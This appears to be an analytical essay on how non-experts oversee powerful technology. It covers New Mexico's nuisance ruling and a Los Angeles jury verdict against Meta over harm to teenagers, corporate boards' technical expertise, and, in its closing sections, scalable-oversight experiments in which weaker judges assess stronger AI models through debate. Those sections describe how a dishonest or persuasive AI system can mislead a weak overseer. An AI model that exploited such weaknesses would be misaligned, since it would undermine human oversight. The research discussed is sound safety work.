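Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase in May without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites the evidence for each of his findings.

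| Finding | Meta's own documents | Outside experts | People with direct experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta designed its apps to hold teenagers' attention | Presentations from 2020 to 2023 | Specialists in algorithms and platform design | None cited |
| Its recommendations connected predatory adults with children | A test from 2019 and a staff chat from 2020 | None cited | Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director |
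| Its public reports did not reveal the real risks | The reports themselves | A specialist in reducing harm on platforms | Béjar |
| The platforms contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis | Some data on heavy use | A psychologist, two psychiatrists and a health scientist | State health officials |
| The harm spread to schools and the police | None cited | A specialist in child welfare | School heads and investigators |

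Meta's documents are the best evidence for the first two findings, because its staff wrote them for each other. A May 2020 presentation used arrows to connect fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. In June 2019, an internal test found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who win children's trust in order to abuse them. This proves that Meta knew it was introducing teenagers to groomers. It doesn't prove that the algorithm favoured teenagers when it dealt with groomers, because Biedscheid gives no comparable figure for recommendations to ordinary adults.

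Some of the damaging evidence came from Meta's side. According to a 2022 presentation, a defence exhibit, an estimated 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use in a given week. Meta's lawyers may have wanted to show the judge that more than 80% did not.

Béjar, who later tested Instagram's safety tools, had led engineering for user protection at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He testified that a product that is very good at matching people with their interests will do the same for a man whose interest is little girls. People can follow that explanation without mathematics, and the 2019 test supports it.

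He also described the reports in which Meta estimates how much content on its platforms breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, one of the state's experts, testified that these reports measure the company's success at detecting problems, not how common the problems are. Even an accurate percentage could mislead parents. If one post in 2,000 is bullying and a girl sees 1,000 posts a week, she has a 39% chance of seeing at least one bullying post that week. Few parents would have found the reports anyway, because users had to go through several menus to reach them, as a courtroom demonstration showed.

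Meta's documents were least useful on whether the platforms had damaged children's mental health, which was also the hardest question for a judge without scientific training. Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and reviewed published research. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one concern, he estimated that share at 21%.

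To see where such a percentage comes from, suppose 30 of 100 heavy social media users are depressed, compared with 20 of 100 light users. If heavy use explains the whole difference, it accounts for 10 of the 50 cases, or 20%. But if depressed teenagers just spend more time on their phones, the survey would show the same numbers and heavy use would account for none of the cases. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but a single survey can't show whether the depression or the heavy use came first.

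Justin McCrary, an expert for Meta, criticised Ward's analysis, and three others testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid called McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete but did not explain what was missing, and he thought the other three took too narrow a view of the evidence. He also noted that none of those three regularly treats patients, which has little bearing on a dispute about statistics. He may well have been right to prefer Ward, but hearing experts from both sides still left him to choose between them, which is a gap in the theory of rival advocates.

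The law made Biedscheid's choice somewhat easier, because in New Mexico a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm. He also wrote that he would have expected Meta's design to increase anxiety and sleep loss even without the percentages. He accepted that poverty, violence and other companies' platforms also hurt children in the state, and that criminals who blackmail children with sexual images mainly use Snapchat, but neither point excused Meta.

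### Treating Instagram as a factory

Meta's lawyers had compared its platforms to a polluting factory. They argued that a court can order a factory's owner to stop the pollution, but not to close the factory or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. His order covers Facebook and Instagram users in New Mexico for five years. Among other things, Meta must:

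- limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across the two apps;
- stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours;
- hide the number of "likes" on posts unless a parent agrees to show it;
- never recommend a child's account to an adult stranger, or let such an adult message the child;
- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with under-18s.

The time limit works out at three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users. The judge also spotted an inconsistency in Meta's position on chatbots without needing an expert. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers didn't use its chatbots as intended.

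Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Biedscheid cut the state's plan from 15 years to five and reduced the total further because other companies shared the blame.

He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or content recommendations, although he found that such features make the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers. Meta's competitors use them too and were not in court, so restricting only Meta could have damaged its business. These features also determine how users see other people's posts, so restricting them raises issues under Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. He rejected the state's proposals for the algorithm as "vague and aspirational".

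The factory comparison helped the judge approach an unfamiliar subject, but it fits the algorithm badly. A filter can clean a factory's smoke without changing what the factory makes, whereas the ranking that keeps a girl scrolling is a large part of Instagram's product. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed that he left alone the features she thinks matter most. It also quotes Sonia Livingstone, who says it is unclear which features harm children most, because the harm comes from their combination. If she is right, a judge who removes one feature at a time may achieve little.

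### Why the judge did not order strict age checks

Most of these protections work only if Meta knows which users are children. Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but he declined to order the strict checks that New Mexico wanted.

Biedscheid's main obstacle was COPPA, a 1998 law that Congress passed to give parents control over children's data. It requires parental consent before a service knowingly collects a young child's data, and its rules count both asking a child for information and passive tracking as collection. This makes it harder to find out which users are children. In early 2026 the FTC said it would not enforce the law in certain cases where a company collects information only to determine a user's age. But the FTC can change its policy, so Biedscheid concluded that he could not order such collection.

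He had practical reasons as well. Few 13-year-olds have an identity document, and one of the state's suggestions was to have them prove their age before a judge. App stores and phone companies may know how old a user is, but they were not parties to the case. If Meta alone had strict checks, children would probably move to its rivals. He noted that parliaments, not courts, had made the rules in Britain, the EU and Australia.

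Biedscheid therefore ordered measures that Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must try to develop software within two years that predicts whether a user is under 13. It must ask suspected under-13s for proof of age, and delete the accounts of those who don't provide it within 30 days. Huamani and Schuettler point out that it is unclear what would count as proof. The New Mexico Department of Justice nevertheless lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms it won, but admits in a note below the list that the court did not require "hard" verification.

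### Who will check that Meta complies

New Mexico also asked for an independent child-safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the state had not made clear what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance. Meta will instead file a public report on its own progress every six months. If the state thinks Meta has broken the order, it can ask the court for penalties. The state can also have other agencies or outside experts review parts of Meta's compliance, and the judge may appoint a specialist if one requirement keeps causing disputes.

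The state can test several requirements without relying on Meta's reports. Its investigators, who have already run decoy accounts, can pose as a 14-year-old and check whether an adult's account can message her or whether she receives notifications at midnight. For other requirements, they will depend on Meta's figures. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse images by at least 5% over the five years, but Meta also measures the starting rate, and nobody knows how many images it misses. The order also doesn't make clear whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points, so if the rate starts at 60%, the target could be 63% or 65%.

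Researchers may provide another check. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to keep its research data available, and it let university review boards, rather than Meta, decide who qualifies to use it.

None of this may happen soon. Meta said it would appeal against both the verdict and the ruling, and an appeal pauses the five-year period if the company posts a bond. Torrez expected the appeals to last months or years, report Volack and Zahn (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*. (A $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won in October belongs to a separate case about user data, and experts give Meta a strong chance of reducing it, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.)

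Before the ruling, Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the state. Its lawyers argued that building separate apps for New Mexico made no economic or engineering sense and that the state was unfairly singling the company out, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. Meta knows far better than any judge what compliance would cost, so a judge can't easily tell whether the company is describing a real difficulty or bargaining. Biedscheid partly avoided this problem by adopting many of Meta's own proposals, which the company could hardly call impossible.

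### Kaley's case in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles jury heard the case of one person, Kaley, called K.G.M. in court papers. She was 20 and testified that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or 11, depending on the report. She said the apps had contributed to her depression and a distorted view of her appearance. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but the last two settled before the trial.

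Her lawyers, like New Mexico's, used internal documents. One said that to "win big with teens" Meta had to "bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, though the app's minimum age was 13.

The companies argued that Kaley's problems had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube added that she had watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

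The abuse is a serious alternative explanation, but the other two points are weaker. Therapists may not record social media as a cause if they never ask about it. When a New Mexico clinic started to screen its young patients, it found that social media played a significant role in about 30% of cases. YouTube's figure covers only the period since 2020, when the company launched its short videos and Kaley was about 14, so it leaves out most of the childhood she was suing over.

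The jurors had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that social media was the main cause. Instagram's owner could therefore be liable even if abuse at home had done more damage than Instagram. Because of Section 230, the court also told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw. That was a strange instruction, since an endless feed would hold few children's attention without its content.

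Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours before finding Meta and YouTube liable by a vote of 10 to 2, with nine votes required (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. The sum is small for companies of this size, but about 2,000 related lawsuits were pending, and the same award in each would total $12 billion. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube planned to do the same (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

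### What insiders had already revealed

Lawyers in both cases had some idea of what to ask Meta for, because a former employee had already shown what the company studied. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the American financial regulator. They included 19 studies on teenagers' mental and physical health.

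According to one slide in those documents, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the research, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both claims relied on what girls believed about the app's effect on them, which is weak evidence of its actual effect. Haugen's documents gave outsiders facts they had lacked, but interpreting those facts still required someone who understood surveys.

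The documents on a feature called Project Daisy were easier to interpret, because Meta had run an experiment that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Users reported that this was good for them and for others. Instagram's revenue fell by about 1%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Meta's researchers called the decision to launch a judgement call, and when the feature appeared in May 2021 it was off by default. Five years later, Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts by default for under-18s in New Mexico. Meta had announced the test in 2019, but outsiders learned how it had affected users and revenue only from the leaked documents.

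Béjar could explain how the company worked, which documents often don't show. Someone who has managed the engineers knows which measurements they trusted and which teams kept the data. But former employees may have grievances or a cause to promote, and their knowledge goes out of date. Béjar's last work for Instagram ended in 2021, more than four years before the trial. The other side can cross-examine a witness, though, and lawyers can compare what he remembers with what the company wrote at the time.

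By 2026, a New York University website listed 31 internal Meta studies that whistleblowers had leaked or lawsuits had brought to light, according to After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch, who compiled the list, are not neutral. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they argue that the harm is large enough to affect whole populations.

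These studies are a selected group, because people who leak documents choose alarming ones and plaintiffs' lawyers present the ones that help them win. Thirty-one worrying studies would be stronger evidence if Meta had run 40 on the subject than if it had run 1,000. Project MYST, the study of parental supervision that lawyers showed to both juries, has the same limitation. Meta could show whether these studies are typical by publishing the rest. Milgrom's sceptical listener would take its failure to do so as a sign that the rest are unfavourable, though companies also withhold research to protect privacy and trade secrets.

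How much the selection matters depends on what the studies are used to prove. A single memo can show that Meta knew about a danger while telling parents something else, even if the company also had many reassuring memos. The New Mexico jury mostly had to decide whether Meta had done this. But a researcher estimating how much harm Instagram does would need all the studies, including those with unremarkable results.

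### Years after the harm

Courts can order a company to prevent future harm, but usually only after someone has been harmed and has found a lawyer. A girl who was 13 in June 2019, when Meta found that it was recommending teenagers to groomers, had turned 20 by the time Biedscheid ruled. Kaley was six when she began watching YouTube and 20 when she won her case.

A lawsuit can have some effect before it ends. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers while the case was under way. But his order binds only one company in one state. In August 2026 Meta was also on trial in Tennessee and preparing for a federal trial in California, the first in a suit by 29 states. Judges who hear different experts could set different rules for teenagers in neighbouring states.

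The verdicts also don't settle the scientific dispute. By 2023, research groups at Oxford, the University of California, Irvine, and elsewhere had reported little evidence of a link between social media and poor mental health, while Haidt and Rausch interpret the research very differently. A civil court has to decide which side is more likely to be right, so a girl wins her case if the evidence makes it 60% likely that an app harmed her. A scientist with the same evidence would call the question open and ask for more data. Haidt and Rausch present their review as a mock civil case and use the civil court's standard.

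Torrez now wants New Mexico's legislature to require age verification. Legislators can learn much from the trial record about what Meta knew and when, but neither trial tested whether age checks would make teenagers happier.

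## Company boards and technical knowledge

Under the law of Delaware, where Meta and most other large American companies were incorporated, a director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Meta's directors therefore did not need a lawsuit to see records of the 2019 test in which Instagram recommended teenagers to groomers. But a director has to know a record exists before she can ask for it, and she depends largely on managers to tell her.

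Shareholders elect the board, which sets the chief executive's pay, approves the largest decisions and is supposed to notice when something is going badly wrong. Most directors have other jobs. A board that meets six times a year, for six hours each time, spends 36 hours together, about one engineer's working week. The accounts, acquisitions and lawsuits take up much of that time.

Bad news also passes through several people before it reaches the board. Suppose a platform's researchers produce 80 worrying results in a year, and each result has to go from a researcher to a team manager, a vice-president, the chief executive and then the board. If half get through at each of the four steps, the directors hear of five. This can happen without anyone lying. A vice-president who passes on only what she thinks is important is doing her job, but the directors then depend on her judgement.

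Shareholders see even less. Meta (2026) told them that its board had overseen management's work on young people's health and well-being, "with a focus on key risks". Shareholders cannot tell from this statement which results reached the directors.

### Do companies with technical directors do better?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have twice tried to measure what directors know about technology. *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019, defines digital savvy as an understanding of how emerging technologies will affect a business's success over the next decade. The researchers used software to search 40,000 directors' biographies for words that suggested this understanding, and did not test the directors themselves. They counted a board as savvy if at least three members had this understanding.

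By that measure, 24% of the boards of American-listed companies with revenues above $1 billion were savvy. Their companies did about 30% better than others on several financial metrics. Revenue growth, for instance, was 38% higher, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If other companies grew by 5% a year, that would mean growth of 6.9% for companies with savvy boards.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2024 on 2,788 companies, first with the old list of words and then with a new one that gave more weight to AI. *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Weill, Woerner and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results for the two lists.

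| Boards and word list | Savvy boards | Financial advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 boards, 2019 words | 24% | About 30% on several measures |
| 2024 boards, 2019 words | 72% | None that was statistically significant |
| 2024 boards, 2024 words | 26% | Return on equity 10.9 percentage points above the industry average |

Weill and colleagues conclude that basic digital knowledge had become normal and that knowledge of AI now made the difference. That may be right, but directors may also have learned which words to put in their biographies. By 2024 it was widely known which companies had benefited from AI, so a list of AI-related words will tend to pick out those companies' directors, whether or not they contributed to that success.

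Success could also bring in savvy directors, because a rich, growing company can recruit almost anyone it likes. Company size matters too, because larger companies tend to have larger boards, which are more likely to include several savvy directors by chance. Weill and colleagues found that the companies with savvy boards were worth far more than their industry average. If one director in five is savvy and companies choose at random, a board of eight has a 20% chance of including at least three savvy directors, and a board of twelve has a 44% chance.

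Even if savvy directors raise profits, the studies provide little evidence about whether they are better overseers. A director who understands recommendation algorithms could ask why Instagram suggests children's accounts to strangers, or how to keep the children watching for longer. Only the second question is likely to improve return on equity. One director told the MIT researchers that a technology committee "helps our company explore new growth", which is a good reason to have one but is unrelated to safety.

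### How many directors know about AI

In 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 83% of S&P 500 boards had named AI a material risk, but only 2.7% of their directors had disclosed expertise in it, according to Business Chief (2026). These boards have about 11 members on average, so at least 70% of them had no director with disclosed AI expertise.

That is hard to reconcile with the 26% of boards that MIT counted as savvy about AI. The companies in MIT's sample had about ten directors each, so if a quarter of the boards had three savvy members, at least 7.5% of all directors were savvy. The samples differ, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from the definitions. MIT's list included terms such as "privacy technology", which might well appear in the biography of a former head of compliance. Some directors may also know a good deal about AI that their companies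 did not think to disclose.

Few boards seem to treat learning about AI as urgent. The National Association of Corporate Directors found that 17% of boards had a plan for educating directors about AI and 6% had a committee dedicated to overseeing it, according to a news report quoted by the blogger Currier.

### What the law requires of directors

American law does not require directors to be experts. Delaware's Court of Chancery described their duty of oversight in 1996, in a case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors can breach this duty by making no effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it.

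The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied directors' duty of oversight to Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Managers already had reports of tests that found the bacteria in some of the company's plants. But the board had no food-safety committee, no regular process for hearing about contamination and no schedule for discussing it, according to JD Supra.

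The directors replied that managers had worked to comply with food-safety rules and had updated the board on operations. The court held that the directors could not simply rely on what managers chose to report, as Mondaq notes. It let the shareholder's claim proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the parties later settled for $60 million. Under the court's test, quoted in Skadden (2019), a board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable monitoring system in place.

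A Blue Bell director could have met that standard without knowing how listeria survives in a factory drain. She needed test results on the agenda every quarter. Even a director who cannot interpret the results can notice when they are missing and ask why.

The standard is low, though, and shareholders find it hard to prove a breach. If a platform's managers report a 95% removal rate every quarter and nobody asks how many harmful videos the software missed, the directors have probably still met their legal duty, because they have a reporting system and have read the reports. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they monitored a risk, even if the risk remains. In September 2026 the directors of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, asked a Delaware judge to dismiss a child-safety suit, arguing in part that the board had consistently monitored safety risks, according to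 Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*.

Directors also owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to its users. Kramer Levin reports that in 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Meta's board should consider how its decisions affected its shareholders' investments in other companies. If the duty doesn't cover those investments, it certainly doesn't cover a 13-year-old who uses Instagram. It protects her only where harming her is illegal or would cost Meta money.

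### Meta's directors in court

The longest test of Meta's board concerned privacy. In 2012 Facebook agreed to an FTC order on how it handled users' data. Shareholders sued in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, alleging that the directors had failed to make sure the company obeyed the order. They later alleged that the board had also overpaid in its $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The directors denied all the allegations.

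Facebook's board had technical knowledge. The defendants included Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers, Reed Hastings, who trained as a computer scientist and co-founded Netflix, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. MIT's software would surely have classified them as savvy. The shareholders alleged that these directors knew about the problem and did not confront Zuckerberg. A judge who let the case proceed in 2023 described it as a story of "directors who were on notice of the law breaking", according to News4Jax (2023). At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true.

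Shareholders had to go to court to see the company's records, and eventually received 33,888 pages. The trial began in July 2025 and ended after one day of testimony, when the parties agreed to settle for $190 million. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion and that insurers would pay the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) adds that no Caremark claim had ever reached trial before, so the settlement left judges without a ruling on how much a board must do in this position.

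Under the settlement terms set out in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), a Meta board committee will receive a quarterly summary of all identified privacy issues, and Zuckerberg will no longer decide whether a director has a conflict of interest. The notice does not require Meta to appoint a director with more technical knowledge.

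A separate suit from 2023 accuses Meta's directors of ignoring child sexual exploitation and human trafficking on the company's platforms. The complaint, which the Rhode Island Treasury (2023) published, lists years of warnings, including a BBC investigation, a threat by Apple to remove Meta from its app store, and a shareholder proposal about child exploitation that the board opposed in 2020. Fortune (2024) reports that a lawyer for the shareholders said company documents suggested the board had hardly discussed the subject, if at all. Meta replied that it had spent more than a decade fighting these abuses. If the lawyer is right, the case resembles Blue Bell's, except that the public warnings were much more prominent. The court later paused the suit while cases in California and Texas continued, according to Law360's *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*.

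Shareholders who accuse Meta of misleading them about child safety have had mixed results in court. In October 2024 a federal judge dismissed one such suit, partly because securities law did not require Meta to detail how severe the exploitation on its platforms was (Insurance Journal, 2024). Another suit, about Instagram's effect on young people, had partly survived a motion to dismiss a month earlier (Goodwin, 2025). By spring 2026 the plaintiffs had added claims about age verification, and Meta had again asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026).

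Most shareholders could not have replaced the board anyway. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, but his shares carry ten votes each, so out of every 100 shares, his 13 have 130 votes and the other 87 have 87. That gives him roughly 60% of the votes, enough to replace the directors, who have the power to dismiss him as chief executive. *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* (Behar, 2026) reports that a 2021 proposal on how Meta governs content won 63% of the independent shareholders' votes but failed with 19% of the total. Andrew Behar runs As You Sow, the shareholder group behind that proposal, so he has a stake in the argument, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

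Meta's shareholders may now have to pay for what its board did not prevent. In September 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states and thousands of families that it had designed its apps to addict children. Behar notes that if YouTube and TikTok refuse to join, the sum falls to about $12 billion and the promised protections for teenagers never take effect.

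### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She must have meant its outside members, because three other directors worked at the company, including the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who was among the world's leading experts on the technology. Nobody told the outside directors about the release in advance, though they would have needed no technical expertise to understand that the company was about to release a chatbot.

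Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said that he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI's staff may also have had a fairly innocent reason for not telling the board. The company presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model much like ones it had already released, and staff did not expect a sensation, so they may not have thought it worth the board's time. But under discretionary reporting, which the Blue Bell court criticised, managers decide what is important enough to report, so the board will not hear about the things they have underestimated. A rule requiring the company to notify directors before every public release would have covered ChatGPT, however minor it seemed.

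When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had formal authority to remove him but little real authority.

Anthropic has tried to make its board independent through a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, according to the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The trustees cannot directly hold shares in the company, so they have less financial reason to approve a profitable but dangerous model. They may still not know which models are dangerous. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was a prominent researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, but he left in 2024 for a government job. The others came mainly from global health and public policy.

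Trustees without technical knowledge can elect directors who have it, or ask for the findings of the evaluators embedded in the company. Either way, they have to judge experts in a field outside their own, and their independence does not help them much.

### Adding one technical director

A board that lacks technical knowledge can add an engineer, but the MIT researchers found no financial advantage for companies with only one or two tech-savvy directors. A board chair told them that adding one such director had not changed much, and that "when we had two, they talked mostly to each other". With a third, the chair said, technology became part of every discussion. This is one person's recollection about business strategy, but it suggests that a board is more likely to ignore a single expert than to follow their advice.

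Directors without technical training would sometimes be right to defer to an engineer on their board. Suppose nine such directors each have a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a safety feature works. If they judge independently and vote, the majority is right about 73% of the time, so an engineer who is right 80% of the time is more reliable than the vote. In practice, the nine have all read the same management papers and will tend to make the same mistakes, which strengthens the case for deferring to her.

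Few of a board's decisions are purely technical. An engineer on the board can say that a filter will miss one in three messages from groomers, but whether to launch the product anyway is a question about children, money and the law, and her expertise gives her no special authority to answer it. If the other directors get used to following her on technical questions, they may follow her on these broader ones without noticing. Managers would then also have only one person to persuade.

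A director who knows the industry may also have interests of her own, since she has usually worked in it. *Financial expertise of directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards, but that the extra loans went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. The bankers' influence seems to have served lenders better than shareholders. Expert directors can also miss what managers have hidden. A former professor of accounting chaired the audit committee of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud.

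Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, a British professional body, writes in MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* that the most effective boards will be those that can combine technical knowledge with judgement and accountability, not necessarily those with the most technical knowledge. A technical director is probably most useful if she helps her colleagues ask better questions instead of answering for them. She might warn them that a removal rate can mislead, and let another director question the chief executive about it. The board could also hear from the company's safety researchers every quarter without their managers present. The directors might not follow everything the researchers said, but they would hear about more than five of the 80 worrying results.

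## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger AI systems

Directors, regulators and court judges seldom find out whether their decisions were right, so it is hard to say how often they are. AI researchers can measure how often an overseer is right by using questions with known answers. They choose a judge, either a person or an AI model, who lacks the knowledge or ability to answer the questions reliably. They then compare how often the judge is right with and without help from a stronger AI system.

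Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Developers need such methods because they train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that a person or another AI system approves, and some of those answers only look good. Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who consulted an unreliable chatbot on difficult tasks did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did by themselves.

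### Two systems argue before a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue before a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. During training, the systems play this game many times and adjust to the verdicts.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no useful reply. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem herself, because the system that recommended Alaska has a reason to mention it.

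A debate can also settle a question that the judge has no time to check. Suppose two AI systems have analyzed 1,024 videos. The first reports that 300 are harmful, and the second disputes that total. The first then gives a count for each half of the videos, perhaps 140 and 160. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the second system identifies which half to dispute. The first splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the dispute is over a single video, and the judge watches it. Irving and colleagues use this halving method to count prime numbers, and show that in theory it lets a judge settle problems far too large for her to solve.

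The method proposed in "AI safety via debate" depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The claim holds in the video example because the dispute narrows to something the judge can see. A dispute about whether an app makes teenagers anxious may never narrow that far. A dishonest system might also give an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Economists who model rival advocates usually assume that the judge understands evidence once somebody has found it, but experiments can test what happens when she doesn't.

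### Missing facts and missing ability

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. Each question had two possible answers. Some judges followed a debate between debaters who had the full story and could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

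| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who judged with the help of a debate were almost as accurate as readers with access to the stories, who had scored 89% in earlier research. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. A regulator who hears only from the company is like a judge with a single adviser, and the company's skill at presenting its case makes her more likely to judge wrongly.

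These judges lacked only facts, which the verified quotations supplied. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested judges that lacked ability. In most of their nine sets of questions, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every set. Compared with the judge answering alone, though, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then it did no better than giving the judge the article to read. On the other questions, debate helped little or not at all.

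Kenton and colleagues also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. An adviser can therefore mislead a weak judge without trying to, which is worrying for any regulator who learns about a product mainly from its maker.

The results are consistent with a distinction between information asymmetry and a lack of expertise. Overseers who lack facts can often get them from two rivals or by legally demanding documents, but hearing more of an argument helps much less if they can't follow it.

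### Which judges benefit from a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave a better idea of how much ability a judge needs. In its experiments, a strong model wrote a computer program or attempted a logic puzzle. A critic, run on the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure of accuracy, and made no difference in the other two.

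In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these differences plausibly explain the results. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. One independent critique with specific claims that a regulator can check might be as useful to her as a long hearing.

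*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them began with a false belief. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard from a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

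The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because there were only two possible answers, and the group would have reached about 50% if the debate had just made everyone guess. With about 90 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to the more confident people, produced the best result, 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy, which suggests that a board or committee might benefit from recording its members' opinions before they talk.

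Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models tested, fell from 72% to just under 48%, which is no better than random guessing.

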